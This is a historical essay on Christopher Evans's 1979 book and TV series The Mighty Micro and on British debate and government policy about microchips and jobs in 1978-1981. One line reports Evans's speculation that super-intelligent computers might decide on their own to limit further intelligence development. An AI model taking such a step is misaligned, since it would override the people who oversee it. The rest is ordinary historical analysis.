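# The influence of Christopher Evans's The Mighty Micro on British debate about microelectronics

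## What The Mighty Micro said, in print and on television

*The Mighty Micro* was a 1979 book by Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and a six-part television series that the commercial network ITV showed between October and December of the same year. In both, Evans told a general audience that computers cheap and small enough to go into almost anything would transform work, medicine, education and politics by the end of the century. He died on 10 October 1979, aged 48, after the book was published but before the series aired. The historian Christopher Olewicz, in *The Lost Hope of ‘The Mighty Micro’*, calls the series "arguably the most influential television programme ever shown in Britain". Testing that claim means first establishing what Evans told people, particularly about jobs, and when they could have read or heard it.

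### The chip and its price

A microprocessor is a computer's central processor, the part that carries out instructions, on a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers etch its circuits into the surface, and finer etching fits more computing power into the same area. The sociologist Craig Calhoun (1981) wrote in *The Microcomputer Revolution* that lines one-tenth as wide allow a hundred times as many circuits on a chip. By then an everyday chip about a centimetre square could outperform 100,000 transistors, and the most popular models cost about three dollars each.

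Calhoun added that microcomputers could do very little that older computers could not. They mattered because they were cheap, small and reliable and used little electricity. A firm could now put a computer inside a watch, a toy or a machine tool, where nobody would have considered installing one before.

In Britain this was both exciting and frightening, because a three-dollar component that could follow any fixed routine could do what a great many people did for a living. The BBC documentary *Now the Chips Are Down* had raised the issue on television in March 1978. The socialist writer Chris Harman quoted a report to government by Iann Barron and Ray Curnow that forecast 10 to 15 per cent unemployment, roughly the peak of the 1930s depression. Nobody really knew how chips would affect employment. Malcolm Peltu, book reviewer for Personal Computer World (1979), described a consultant who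 kept a file of predictions as a party game. Given any number up to about five million, he would find a forecast that chips would create or destroy that many jobs. Businesses wanted guidance too, and in September 1979 the Butler Cox Foundation, a research service for computing managers, sent its members a report by Edward Goldblum (1979), *Management Services and the Microprocessor*.

### Evans before the book

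Evans had been making his case in public for more than two years by then. He had worked at the National Physical Laboratory since 1964 and headed its unit that studied how people and machines interact. Peltu, who knew him well, listed the unit's projects in a tribute for Personal Computer World (1980). One was Mickie, a system that interviewed patients about symptoms such as abdominal pain and could make some routine diagnoses. It had proved successful in hospital use. Another, Mavis, gave disabled people new ways to operate a computer.

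In May 1977 Evans chaired Britain's first conference on personal computing and called the micro a "turning point in computer development". He told the audience that computing had until then belonged to big business and big organisations, and that the micro would bring it to an enormous range of people. He broadcast regularly on London's Capital Radio and the BBC World Service, and recorded interviews with the pioneers of computing. Some scientists with a more academic approach disliked his populism, which Peltu thought they undervalued.

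### The argument of the book

Evans built the book on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Jack Shafer described the comparison in *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, his review of the American edition for Reason. The steam engine had multiplied what human muscle could do by providing portable, economical power, and Evans expected the microprocessor to do the same for the brain by providing portable, very cheap computation. He therefore expected social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but much faster.

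Evans argued that no country could opt out. Firms with chips in their factories and products would use less energy and produce more, and their competitors would have to do the same or close. On television he applied this argument to whole nations. In *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, Darren D’Addario (2013) quotes him warning that those who lagged would grow steadily less competitive, like the countries that missed the Industrial Revolution and remained "locked in medieval standards of living". Shafer concluded that trade unions demanding government limits on robots would be fighting a battle that industry had already decided. The scorn in that passage is probably Shafer's, as he was writing for a libertarian magazine and went on to hope that chips would shrink the state, but the premise that nobody could stop the change came from Evans.

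Evans divided his forecasts into short, middle and long terms, which together ran to about the year 2000. The forecasts varied enormously in scale. The back cover of the American paperback, which Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* reprints, lists some of the more saleable ones: toys that respond to speech, robots to cut the lawn, and a pocket-sized diagnostic aid for doctors.

Evans expected chips to take over some of the work of the professions as well as routine work. Naylor Hillary, in *In love with a computer*, a 1981 review for the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, singled out the question of whether people would come to accept a medical computer as at least as reliable as a "real" doctor. Evans was extrapolating from Mickie, which he had helped to build and which already took patients' histories.

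*The Mighty Micro* made its boldest forecasts for 2001, predicting that by then a whole library would fit into the space of one book, computers would shake political systems to their foundations, and everyone would work a 20-hour week and retire at fifty.

Someone who starts work at sixteen, works 40 hours a week and retires at 65 works for 49 years. Under that last forecast, the same person would work for 34 years at half the weekly hours, or about a third of the lifetime total. Evans was therefore predicting that the economy would need about two-thirds less labour from each person within little more than twenty years.

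Forecasts of this kind had a long history, which Edward Granter traces through the twentieth century in *A dream of ease* (2008). In the early 1930s, John Maynard Keynes imagined a fifteen-hour week but allowed a hundred years for it. Herman Kahn, the American futurologist, suggested in 1967 that annual working hours would fall from 2,000 to between 1,700 and 1,900 by the year 2000. Evans's 20-hour week comes to 1,040 hours a year even without holidays, so he was forecasting a far steeper drop than Kahn over a shorter period. Granter also quotes Sebastian de Grazia, who pointed out in 1962 that wise men had promised more free time every half-century since the Industrial Revolution and had always been wrong.

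### What Evans said about unemployment

Evans's headline forecast concerned everyone's working hours, whereas Barron and Curnow's concerned the share of people with no job at all. Neither Shafer nor Hillary attributes a figure for job losses to him, nor does Olewicz in his account of the series. Hillary called early retirement one of the book's "perplexing matters" but did not present it as a catastrophe.

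On balance, Evans treated the loss of work as a release that would follow a difficult transition. On television he presented robots as an end to drudgery but, in D'Addario's summary, acknowledged that they caused unease about employment. Olewicz found the tone of the series largely positive, and the worries he reports are about who would manage a computerised society, what would happen to people who resisted it, and whether Britain would fall behind unless somebody educated the public at once. Evans therefore saw more danger in Britain moving too slowly than in the loss of work.

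This leaves a gap in the argument. If the economy needs two-thirds less labour, the result is leisure only if people share out the remaining work and the income from it. Otherwise, some people keep their full-time jobs and the others have none. The same technical forecast could therefore lead to a 20-hour week or mass unemployment, depending on politics, and readers could find Evans's forecast cheering or terrifying without misreading him.

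### The ultra-intelligent machine

Evans's forecasts extended as far as what he called the ultra-intelligent machine, a computer more intelligent than any human being. Peltu recalled that Evans expected such machines to become a "beneficial intellectual helpmate to Man". On the back cover, the American publisher called them "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems".

Hillary reports that, in one of his closing speculations, Evans suggested super-intelligent computers might find very advanced intelligence unpleasant and decide to limit any further development. Hillary called these final reflections "heady stuff for common room debates", which seems about right, since they had little to do with the questions facing a British minister or shop steward in 1979.

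### Editions and sales

The London publisher Victor Gollancz released the 254-page hardback of Evans's *The Mighty Micro* in 1979. Library catalogues give only the year, but the book came out shortly before Evans died in October. Peltu's long survey of books about the chip, in the September issue of Personal Computer World, discusses Barron and Curnow's report and *The Collapse of Work* by the trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, but does not mention Evans. That fits publication in late summer or early autumn, though Peltu may have left the book out for other reasons.

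Coronet published a revised paperback, *The Mighty Micro*, with a listed publication date of 1 November 1980. The technology had moved so quickly that the text needed updating within a year. Evans had begun the revision and, according to Hillary, Robin Webster completed it after Evans died. Gollancz issued another new edition in 1982.

Viking Press in New York published the book for American readers as *The Micro Millennium*. Some catalogues date this edition to 1979 and others to 1980. The book had academic as well as popular readers. Calhoun cited it when he wrote that the computer industry looked set to become the most important in the world.

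No sales figures are known for any of these editions, but a paperback and a second Gollancz edition within three years show that two publishers expected the book to keep selling.

### The television series

ATV, one of the regional companies that supplied ITV with programmes, made the television series *The Mighty Micro* (1979). Lawrence Moore produced and directed it, and Evans wrote and presented it. The opening programme, "The Coming of the Microprocessor", ran for 28 minutes. Evans compared the computer revolution with the industrial one, then went back to counting and the importance of numbers. He moved on through the mechanical ancestors of the computer to the valve, the transistor and the silicon chip, explaining how each reduction in size had made computers faster and cheaper. Actors played a millionaire, a chauffeur and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage.

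The first five programmes concentrated on practical uses that viewers could see working. D'Addario noticed online shopping, working from home and new teaching methods among the subjects, and in the fourth programme, "The Introverted Society", a prototype that looked to him like an early Kindle. He thought Evans naive only in believing that the disappearance of paper money would end theft and that powerful technology would make war unattractive. The series as a whole spent much more time on what computers could do than on who might lose a job to them.

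A strike that had shut down most of ITV since August delayed the broadcasts. The network returned on 24 October, so Evans had been dead for at least two weeks when the first programme aired. Some sources confuse the series' credits and dates. Peltu credits it to Thames Television in his Personal Computer World tribute, and Olewicz heads his article with a quotation from the series that he dates to 1981.

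No audience figures for the series have surfaced, but it was shown on a national commercial network and could have reached far more people than a Gollancz hardback. The series also led to a second book, *The Making of the Micro*, a short history of the computer. Evans died before finishing it, and the academic Tom Stonier wrote the foreword and final chapter.

### The sixth programme

Evans died before completing the last part, "All Our Tomorrows". Moore finished it with four guests, who each talked about the future of work. Olewicz quotes them at length.

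I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on Enigma at Bletchley Park and introduced the idea of an ultra-intelligent machine in the 1960s, suggested that robots might do all the manual work and the dull clerical work. The average person might then work for an hour a week. He thought this would be very pleasant if people knew how to use their leisure, but dangerous because they might not. He was also unsure whether humans would turn out to be dispensable.

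Stonier had fewer doubts. He expected that within thirty years no more than a tenth of the labour force would be producing material goods. The rest would work in services, mostly in jobs dealing with people, such as teaching and health care. He saw the difficulty as "knowing how best we can get from here to there".

James Martin, a computer consultant and businessman, had once spent three hours a day commuting to and from Manhattan. He said people could do everything they did in its office towers from a village a hundred miles away, given a satellite link. He believed the technology could create all kinds of new jobs, but conceded that "in a sense nobody is in control" of it.

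Sherman, the research director of the white-collar union ASTMS, gave the harshest warning. He said that people in Britain identify with their jobs, so those who lose them suffer psychologically as well as financially. He wanted the working week cut to three or even two days and the gains from the technology shared out. If Britain adopted the chips without changing its institutions, he foresaw mass unemployment and a government that would have to "run society at bayonet point".

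Sherman added that shorter hours would come only if people negotiated for them, a condition missing from Evans's forecast. In *The Collapse of Work*, published before the series was broadcast, he had already argued for managing the change. The bleakest warning about jobs that Olewicz quotes from *The Mighty Micro* therefore came from a trade unionist who had reached his position independently of Evans.

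## What the dates show about government action before the book

British government policy on microelectronics began before *The Mighty Micro* was published, so the book cannot have started it. Between June 1978 and April 1979, James Callaghan's Labour government ordered studies of how the chip would affect jobs, opened two support schemes for industry, backed a new chip manufacturer and began a campaign to educate managers. Evans's book appeared some months later, and his series later still. The BBC documentary *Now the Chips Are Down*, broadcast on 31 March 1978, is a better candidate because it came earlier, although ministers had begun part of this work before the film as well.

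### The film and its panel

*Now the Chips are Down*, produced by Edward Goldwyn (1978), showed viewers technology that already worked, including a machine that read a book aloud to a blind man, a tractor that ploughed without a driver, an automated Fiat car production line and a warehouse with no staff. It also covered word processors that could supply a secretary with standard paragraphs, and computers that could check how fast supermarket and warehouse employees worked and what mistakes they made. The programme was billed with a warning that the new productivity "will cost millions of jobs" and a question about why nobody was talking about it.

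Goldwyn included work that the chip might create. He cited an information system that the British software firm Logica had built for currency dealers at Chase Manhattan, and offered EMI's body scanner as an example of a new industry. But he ended bleakly. *Computing for the Masses?* (2012), a history by the Science Museum curator Tilly Blyth, quotes the closing narration, in which he called the government "totally unaware of the effects that this technology is going to create". The narrator added that the silence was terrifying, and the screen went black.

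About half an hour of live discussion followed. The BBC's listing for *Now The Chips Are Down* (1978) gives the panel as Mick McLean of the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex University, Robert Clayton, technical director of the electronics company GEC, and Barrie Sherman of ASTMS, who later appeared in Evans's last programme. They spent nine minutes, the longest single stretch, on employment. They discussed how to share out work and wealth, shorter working lives, and the print unions, whose members were resisting new machines because nobody had consulted or retrained them.

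The panel also discussed whether Britain needed its own chip factories and whether the government was moving in the right direction. The BBC's summary of topics includes "government aware and intervening", which is somewhat at odds with the ending viewers had just watched.

### Support for chip makers

The government was already intervening on a small scale. On 10 February 1978, seven weeks before the film, the junior industry minister Bob Cryer described the existing schemes in a written answer in Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. One offered £10 million to British makers of microelectronics and was likely to pay out £2.5 million that year. Another, announced in January 1977, offered £20 million to electronic components firms. Cryer added that his department was discussing a new programme with the industry and that he hoped to announce it within a few months.

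Public support went back even further, as the National Research Development Corporation, a state body that financed inventions, had been backing microelectronics projects since 1968–69 (Hansard, 1979). The industry department's own schemes had committed only about £11 million to microelectronics over a decade, according to a minister's estimate in December 1978 (Hansard, 1978).

On 26 July 1978, Eric Varley, the industry secretary, announced the microelectronics industry support programme that Cryer had promised, with £70 million to spend over five years. According to Hansard, he said it would help firms develop and make some standard products as well as "specials", chips that a manufacturer designs closely with the customer. The department would pay up to half the cost of research projects and up to a quarter of the cost of new plant and buildings.

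Varley said these aims followed the recommendations of a working party of the National Economic Development Council, where ministers, employers and unions discussed the economy. The trade union official Eric Hammond led the working party. Harman complained in *Is a Machine After Your Job?* that the working party's whole message was that the government should give industrialists large sums to catch up with Japan and America.

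Goldwyn's film therefore did not start the support programme. The film might have made the programme larger, since Cryer had given no figure in February. But Varley's stated reasons were exports, imports and the needs of British equipment makers, and Cryer had given the same reasons before the broadcast.

Inmos has a similar history. It was to be a new company making standard, mass-produced chips in competition with the Americans and Japanese, with a large part owned by the state through the National Enterprise Board, which held public stakes in industry. On 9 June, ten weeks after the film, Cryer told the Commons that he had consented to a "major new project" by the board (Hansard). Planning an entire semiconductor company had probably taken longer than ten weeks.

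Iann Barron, who had forecast mass unemployment in his report with Ray Curnow, was one of the three founders of Inmos. He evidently saw no contradiction between expecting chips to destroy jobs and wanting Britain to make them. Ministers put the board's investment in Inmos at £25 million. Harman's figure is £50 million, probably because he counted a second instalment the board had planned but not yet paid.

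### Questions about jobs

It is harder to show that official interest in employment began before the film. On 15 May 1978 the Labour MP Max Madden asked what the Department of Employment was doing about microprocessors and white-collar work. According to Hansard, the minister John Golding replied that the department was considering "how best to set about research in this area", so it seems to have had little to report.

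The Conservative MP Michael Shersby asked more broadly that month about machines that would "eliminate many jobs" over the next decade. In a reply recorded in Hansard on 25 May, the government referred to "present studies" and promised to use the extra wealth from new technology to expand employment elsewhere. When Shersby asked how, Golding replied in Hansard on 8 June that he had nothing to add to an answer given on 2 May.

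If the *Sunday Times* was right, ministers were less relaxed in private. On 4 June, in a passage Harman quotes, its correspondent described a "nagging fear in and around the cabinet" that service jobs would not absorb the people no longer needed in manufacturing. The paper attributed this at least partly to silicon chips.

The same month, Callaghan instructed the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS), the Cabinet Office think tank, to be the focal point for work on the technology's social and employment effects, as a minister later recounted in Hansard. The Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development (ACARD), a body of outside advisers, was already at work. According to Hansard, Varley said on 10 July that ACARD was studying the uses of microelectronics and their implications for education and manpower, and should finish by autumn. The CPRS would then follow up within government.

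The Department of Employment set up its own three-member study group at the beginning of July. Golding pointed out in Hansard that the department had worked on the subject before then, but he did not say when that work began.

Callaghan reportedly began a study of microcomputers in January 1978, two months before the film. If so, Goldwyn's charge of total unawareness was wrong when he made it. But no January study appears in the parliamentary answers. The earliest instruction attributed to Callaghan there dates from June, and in May the employment department was still working out how to start. The January study may have been an early stage of ACARD's work, which must have started before July. A minute from Callaghan's office or ACARD's terms of reference would settle the question.

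### How far the film moved ministers

Going by the dates, the film could have influenced the inquiries into jobs. Parliamentary questions on the subject came within weeks of the broadcast, and Callaghan's instruction came within three months. Blyth calls the film's impact enormous, and cites as evidence that the Prime Minister's office asked the BBC for a copy that same night, that a trade union made 78 copies to show its members, and that MPs spoke in Parliament about the elimination of jobs.

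Blyth's evidence for the copies is an interview that Goldwyn gave the Science Museum in 2006, 28 years after the broadcast. Goldwyn was in a position to know, but he was describing the success of his own film. Her parliamentary evidence is Shersby's question, which does not mention the film. Shersby could have seen it, read about chips in the newspapers or heard from worried constituents in Uxbridge.

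In an interview for Connected Histories of the BBC's *Horizon at 50* (2014), Goldwyn said that while researching the film he had consulted civil servants working for the industry minister, Gerald Kaufman. They thanked God that he was making it, because they could not get anybody in government to pay attention. He then asked Kaufman's press officer to let the minister see a rough cut before an interview, and she refused. The film's ending came from his bicycle ride over Hammersmith Bridge afterwards, when he saw a bus driver who was plainly not worried about microprocessors and concluded that he himself was the only person who was.

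This is good evidence of how the film came to accuse the government of silence, but weaker evidence that the government was silent. Kaufman's department was running two support schemes and would soon discuss a third with the industry. The civil servants may have meant that ministers ignored the social consequences of chips, which fits the records better than a general lack of interest in the technology.

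The best-known story about the film is that the Cabinet watched it. *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, the BBC's history of its later computing campaign, introduces this story with the words "Rumour has it". Goldwyn did not mention a Cabinet showing in his 2014 interview, although he talked at length about his trouble in getting one minister to look at the film. A request from Downing Street for a copy could easily have grown into a story about a Cabinet screening as people retold it. Confirming the screening would require Cabinet papers or a minister's diary.

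Later writers have made the causal claim more confidently. A timeline by TPEA, an educational technology association, credits the broadcast with having "set a ball rolling in government". *Microelectronics in education* (2011), an article for science teachers, instead traces the early initiatives in education to a 1978 address to the nation by Callaghan. Neither gives *The Mighty Micro* as the starting point. Callaghan reportedly counted the film among the jolts that woke the country up. This is stronger testimony than the Cabinet rumour, but as a politician who had just spent a great deal on microelectronics, he had reason to say that the public had needed waking.

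### Teaching industry to use the chip

Making chips in Britain would achieve little if British firms did not use them in products. Hansard records that on 4 July 1978 Varley announced an interim microprocessor application project with an initial £15 million. He postponed a fuller statement until ministers had considered ACARD's report.

By November the subject had become fashionable, which irritated some people. In an exchange recorded in Hansard on 28 November, the Labour MP Frank Hooley complained of "fantastic romancing" about the effect on manpower, though he thought the effect could still be serious. The employment minister Harold Walker refused to estimate job losses before Callaghan had spoken to the National Economic Development Council.

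Callaghan did so on 6 December. The council received the CPRS report and a joint paper by three secretaries of state, and he announced that the application project would grow to £55 million. Computer Weekly (1978) ran the headline "Premier puts £100m into micros" the following week. The CPRS, as quoted by Harman, argued that Britain must get ahead of its competitors in using the technology or "it will be a case of the devil taking the hindmost". Evans told television viewers much the same thing ten months later.

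The government declined to estimate how many jobs were at stake. According to Hansard, Golding said on 11 December that nobody could produce detailed forecasts of the losses and gains. Ministers were "neither complacent nor unduly pessimistic", and believed falling behind other countries would itself cause mass unemployment.

Hansard records a minister explaining in February 1979 that £10 million of the £55 million was for awareness and training. The department had already worked with the National Computing Centre to double the number of short courses for engineers, and Varley had announced a three-year programme of seminars for industrialists in October 1978. David Mitchell, a Conservative MP, wrote in January 1980 that the campaign had brought more than 50,000 people from business into its workshops during 1979 and presented the subject to over 12,000 trade unionists.

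Government action before the book was not aimed mainly at the general public. On 2 April 1979 the Labour MP Renée Short asked for peak-time television advertisements about what microelectronics would do to jobs and the economy. According to Hansard, the industry minister Alan Williams refused because the effects would depend on decisions in individual firms and nobody could predict them all. Evans's series that autumn was more willing to make predictions.

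### What the Conservatives kept

Labour's commitments to microelectronics came to £150 million shortly before the general election of May 1979. The minister Les Huckfield gave the breakdown, which excluded defence spending, in Hansard on 27 March: £70 million for chip makers, £25 million for Inmos and £55 million for applications. According to Harman, the *Financial Times* had reported in December that the total was more than £400 million. That figure must have included much other spending.

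By early March the department had approved £3.3 million for projects to put microprocessors into products and processes, but Huckfield admitted in Hansard that actual payments were "negligible", so a new government could have cancelled most of the programme cheaply.

A Conservative Party pamphlet that survives as Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979) dismissed "Mr Callaghan's £100m" as too little money, wrongly applied. Margaret Thatcher's government reviewed the schemes after taking office but kept them.

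The results appear in Hansard's *Information Technology* (1980), the record of a Commons debate on 11 July 1980. A junior industry minister opened the debate by putting support for the microelectronics industry at £55 million, about a fifth less than the £70 million Varley had announced. He said that a similar sum was available for applications and awareness, which was roughly unchanged from Labour's plans. The National Enterprise Board was also continuing its work. The minister warned against "the bottomless-purse lane", but the programme he was defending was recognisably Labour's.

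The dates do not settle whether Evans influenced the 1979 review, because ministers or officials could have read or watched him while they were deciding what to keep. In his opening speech in July 1980, the minister mentioned neither Evans nor Goldwyn's film. He justified the schemes by pointing to foreign competition and Britain's strengths in software and telecommunications, arguments that had circulated in Whitehall before either programme.

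The dates do not rule out an earlier influence by Evans himself. He was already speaking publicly about microcomputers, and his laboratory belonged to the Department of Industry, so he could have influenced colleagues there long before he published anything for Gollancz. However, the ministers never refer to him in their answers of 1978 and 1979. A list of schemes and sums also cannot show whether the book and series kept the public worried, or hopeful, once the government had acted. Evidence of that has to come from people who were arguing about chips and jobs at the time and from the authorities they cited.

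## What people wrote and said at the time about chips and jobs

Some of the people who argued about chips and jobs between 1978 and 1981 had clearly read Evans. Within a month of his death, a Liberal peer cited him as having predicted that jobs would vanish. In 1981, by contrast, two left-wing academics attacked him for promoting the leisure society. But the argument was well under way before his book came out. By the summer of 1979, unions, Conservatives and socialists had all taken positions, and the white-collar union ASTMS had supplied much-quoted figures.

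### What the unions expected

Clive Jenkins, the general secretary of ASTMS, wrote *The Collapse of Work* with his colleague Barrie Sherman. The journalist Peter Paterson (1979) set out their reasoning in *Chippy*, his review for the *Spectator*. They expected chips to spread through offices and factories whatever anyone did. They expected 5 million unemployed by the end of the century if Britain embraced the technology, and 5.5 million if it ignored it.

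Those two figures are close, so the case for adopting the chip was mainly that it would make the country rich enough to support five million people without work. Jenkins and Sherman wanted to pay these people the equivalent of average earnings. They proposed to finance the new technology from North Sea oil and pension funds, make planning agreements between government and companies compulsory, and cut the working week sharply.

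Paterson found forecasts like these hard to believe, and noted that some ran as high as nine million. The report that a plant with 24 employees made nearly all of Australia's beer cans began to persuade him. He complained mainly that two trade unionists had said so little about how union members would behave. *The Times* had disappeared from the news-stands in a dispute over new typesetting equipment, and he saw no sign that its printers shared Jenkins's optimism.

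In *The Collapse of Work*, Jenkins and Sherman agreed with Evans that Britain had no choice but to adopt microelectronics, and that the work ethic was a fairly recent habit that people could unlearn. But Evans expected the loss of work to be spread evenly across the population, resulting in a 20-hour week, whereas they expected particular people to lose their jobs and asked who would pay them.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, was more cautious. It supported new technology if unions could negotiate the terms. On 17 July 1979, according to Hansard, the employment minister Jim Lester welcomed its report *Employment and Technology* for recognising that failure to adapt was the greater threat to jobs. In *Personal Computer World*, the Liberal peer Lord Avebury listed the TUC's proposals for sharing out work, which included a 35-hour week, less regular overtime,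 longer holidays and early retirement on better pensions.

Seven people working 40 hours a week do the same 280 hours as eight people working 35. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 35 could therefore create at most one new job for every seven existing ones. Avebury pointed out that unions also expected members to keep their basic pay, which would make each hour of labour a seventh more expensive. He feared that Britain would become less competitive and lose the jobs abroad. If workers also kept their basic pay under Evans's 20-hour week, an hour's work would cost twice as much, so his plan depended on machines raising output enough to cover the difference.

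### The Conservative "non-problem"

The Conservative Political Centre published *Cashing in on the Chips* in May 1979 as one author's contribution to discussion, not as party policy. *Cashing in on the Chips*, as reproduced in Computer Weekly, called the threat to jobs "a non-problem". It argued that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, that employers were already short of labour while unemployment was rising, and that Britain's difficulty was moving people from one job to another.

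The argument was less complacent than the phrase sounds. The author thought that 40 per cent of clerical and administrative staff in private services were at risk, and up to two-thirds in the public sector. Between three and five million workers would need completely new skills within a decade. If Britain used chips only to provide the same service more cheaply, it would face mass unemployment on a scale unseen since the 1880s.

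The pamphlet even defended workers who resisted new machines, because changing jobs could be difficult. Ten years of pension contributions could buy only two or three years of rights in a new employer's scheme, and a council tenant might be unable to move to where the work was. The pamphlet therefore proposed transferable pensions, retraining and easier housing moves.

Evans and the Conservative author disagreed most about the end of the century. The author expected the labour force to start shrinking in about twenty years because of the falling birth rate, while the number of old people rose. Unless Britain made better use of its workers, the author warned, there would be nobody to care for the elderly. Evans would soon forecast retirement at fifty for almost exactly the same date.

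### The socialist replies

Harman was arguing against the Labour government, but his objection also applies to Evans. He wrote that ministers were paying firms to install machines that would destroy jobs, while telling trade unionists who asked for a shorter working week that it was incompatible with pay policy. In his view, employers wanted higher productivity to increase profits, and workers could use the technology to make their own lives easier only if they won control of it. He expected any government, including a Labour one, to oppose them. If Harman was right, cheap computing alone would never bring about a 20-hour week.

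B. K. McNeeney attacked both optimists and pessimists in *The new technology*, a World Socialist Movement article in the *Socialist Standard* for November 1979. Under the heading "Silicon Euphoria" he warned about "half-baked" futures in popular science books and journals, in which chips ran every appliance in a worker's home. Pundits had similarly promised free electricity from nuclear power. Evans's series was on television that month and his book was in the shops, so McNeeney may well have had him in mind, but McNeeney did not name him, and many other people were making similar predictions.

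McNeeney answered the "Silicon hysteria" with a historical comparison. Chip-based equipment sold in the United States could in theory displace 40,000 workers a month, but experts had given the same figure for automation twenty years earlier. They had told a Congressional committee that about 65 per cent of people would be permanently without jobs by 1975. That had not happened because, McNeeney argued, employers install machines when it is profitable, not whenever it is technically possible. This is a good objection to Evans too, since much of his timetable depended on how quickly computers would improve.

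### Two readers of Evans

The clearest example of someone using Evans in the argument about jobs is a speech Lord Avebury gave at the University of Sussex on 1 November 1979. Personal Computer World printed an abridged version in January under the title "The end of work?". Avebury said jobs would vanish at an ever-increasing rate "if prophets like Dr. Chris Evans are to be believed". He said Evans expected computers to take over skilled and professional work as well as dull work, and even to sit as judges. ITV had barely begun to show the series, so Avebury had probably read the book.

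Avebury, however, took his figures from other sources. The software company Logica estimated that one word processor could match the output of three and a half to five typewriters, and ASTMS forecast that up to 3.9 million "information workers" would lose their jobs by 1991. Avebury also doubted that the letter post could survive another twenty years, and its end would eliminate 172,000 jobs.

Avebury accepted Evans's account of the machines but had little confidence in the leisure that was supposed to follow. He wrote that "one dearly wants to believe" in a working week of 16 to 20 hours, but concluded that "a job famine of unprecedented size" was about to hit the world. He feared a society divided between a small information-rich elite and a mass of people with no work or bad work. He wanted to shame the British government into involving the public, as France was doing with film festivals,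 programming contests and open days at government computer centres.

Avebury's talk shows that an active politician knew Evans's work and found it useful. It is weaker evidence that Evans changed Avebury's mind, because the estimates from Logica and ASTMS would have supported the same conclusion without Evans.

Frank Webster and Kevin Robins opposed Evans in *Information Technology: Futurism, Corporations and the State* (1981), an essay for the *Socialist Register*. They quoted his phrase "affluent redundancy" and his hope that the microprocessor would realise "the humanistic dream of universal affluence and freedom from drudgery". They also noted his remark that the world would improve "without the long awaited revolution of the proletariat".

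Webster and Robins argued that writers like Evans had taken the pessimists' forecast of mass unemployment and simply renamed the loss of work as leisure. They thought both sides had ignored the companies building the new systems. GEC, IBM, AT&T and their rivals were investing for profit, with help from governments, and had no reason to deliver a society of abundance. Webster and Robins also criticised socialists for concentrating on saving jobs, which had let the futurists take over the language of liberation and made the left look negative and unimaginative by comparison.

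This is good evidence that Evans mattered to his critics, but they did not single him out. He appears alongside several other writers of optimistic books, and Webster and Robins complained of futurist images coming from "television, bookstalls and the press" in general. His title lasted longer than most. The later academic article *The mis-information society* (1983) refers to "the rhetoric of the 'mighty micro'" as though readers would recognise the phrase.

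### Parliament

Lord Spens, a crossbench peer, opened a Lords debate on unemployment on 20 June 1979, probably before Evans's book was on sale. He explained where his worries came from (Hansard, 1979). A year earlier he had read *The Chips are Down*, a discussion paper that Earth Resources Research had published in April 1978. It was separate from Goldwyn's film, despite its title. He had then written to ASTMS, whose research officer sent him a paper forecasting 3.8 million unemployed by 1985 and over 5 million by 1991. He also thanked the BBC for its help.

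Spens predicted 3 million unemployed by 1984, compared with 1.3 million at the time. His solutions included early retirement, work-sharing and, to audible protest, persuading married women to leave paid work. He wanted people to think in terms of occupations rather than jobs. Evans would have agreed that people needed to prepare for leisure, but Spens had reached this view independently of *The Mighty Micro*.

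The Earl of Gowrie, replying for the government, described the public debate about microelectronics and jobs as "energetic", which it evidently was before Evans joined it in print. According to Hansard, he considered the forecasts of massive job losses "excessively pessimistic" and thought British industry was adapting too slowly for anyone to make a reliable estimate. He still expected unemployment to rise, mainly because of high energy costs, a strong pound and overmanned industries. Rising unemployment after 1979 would therefore have worried people even if nobody had written about chips.

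The Conservative MP Ian Lloyd expressed a hope very like Evans's in the Commons on 17 July 1979. Hansard records that he asked ministers to stress the chip's potential for "eliminating both intellectual and physical drudgery".

When the Commons debated information technology on 11 July 1980, Evans's series had been over for about seven months. The opposition's opening speaker said he had just seen an excellent television programme comparing air travel with the coming of the railways. According to Hansard, he told the House that information technology was the better comparison, as vital to the new industrial revolution as railways had been to the first. Evans had made almost the same argument with the steam engine, but the MP cited the programme about air travel. The comparison was common enough that people could make it without drawing on Evans. The Conservative pamphlet had used steam power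 in May 1979, and Spens had spoken of a new industrial revolution in June.

None of these speakers named Evans, the book or the series, but that proves little about his influence. Other members spoke in the long debates of June 1979 and July 1980 and may have mentioned him, and politicians can be influenced by a popular book or programme without citing it. When the Commons debated information technology again on 27 November 1981, one speaker regretted that so few members had come, according to Hansard (1981).

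### How reviewers received the book

The computer press welcomed Evans. When *Personal Computer World* announced his death in its November 1979 issue, it called *The Mighty Micro* "best-selling" and expected the television version to bring him much wider recognition. The description may be generous, since the magazine gave no sales figure and its staff liked Evans, but it suggests that the book had found readers before the series began.

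Peltu's tribute in Personal Computer World is more useful for judging where Evans stood in the debate. Peltu, a friend of Evans who followed the literature on chips closely, recalled a time capsule of objects from 1978 that Evans had sealed for the London Planetarium, to be opened in 2000. He wrote that whoever opened it should remember that Evans had looked forward with enthusiasm at a time of "general gloomy depression about the future".

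The book also reached readers of science fiction. The novelist John Sladek reviewed it in the October 1980 issue of *Foundation*, a journal produced at North East London Polytechnic. Hillary's newspaper review appeared in New Zealand, so it is not evidence of British opinion. Reviews in the British national press of 1979 would better show how people outside computing received the book.

### Did the media frighten the public?

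In *Who's Afraid Of The Micro Chip?*, an opinion piece in the *Sunday Times* of 22 June, Rory Johnston (1980), public affairs editor of *Computer Weekly*, accused the media of explaining microelectronics "disastrously". He said many people now had the impression that computers could do far more than they could, that most people were bound to lose their jobs, and that the machines would make political tyranny easy.

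Johnston had collected mistaken claims about what chips could do. According to the reprint in INMC 80 News (1981), a computer hobbyists' magazine, *Woman's Weekly* had promised readers a home computer that would get the lawn mowed and the windows cleaned, and ASTMS had claimed that one chip could replace 800 white-collar workers. Johnston estimated, very roughly, that an office machine containing a chip doubled one worker's output and so replaced one person. Even Logica's estimate, which Avebury had used, implied that each word processor would replace no more than four typists.

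These examples show what journalists and campaigners were telling people. They do not show what people believed, and Johnston cited no survey.

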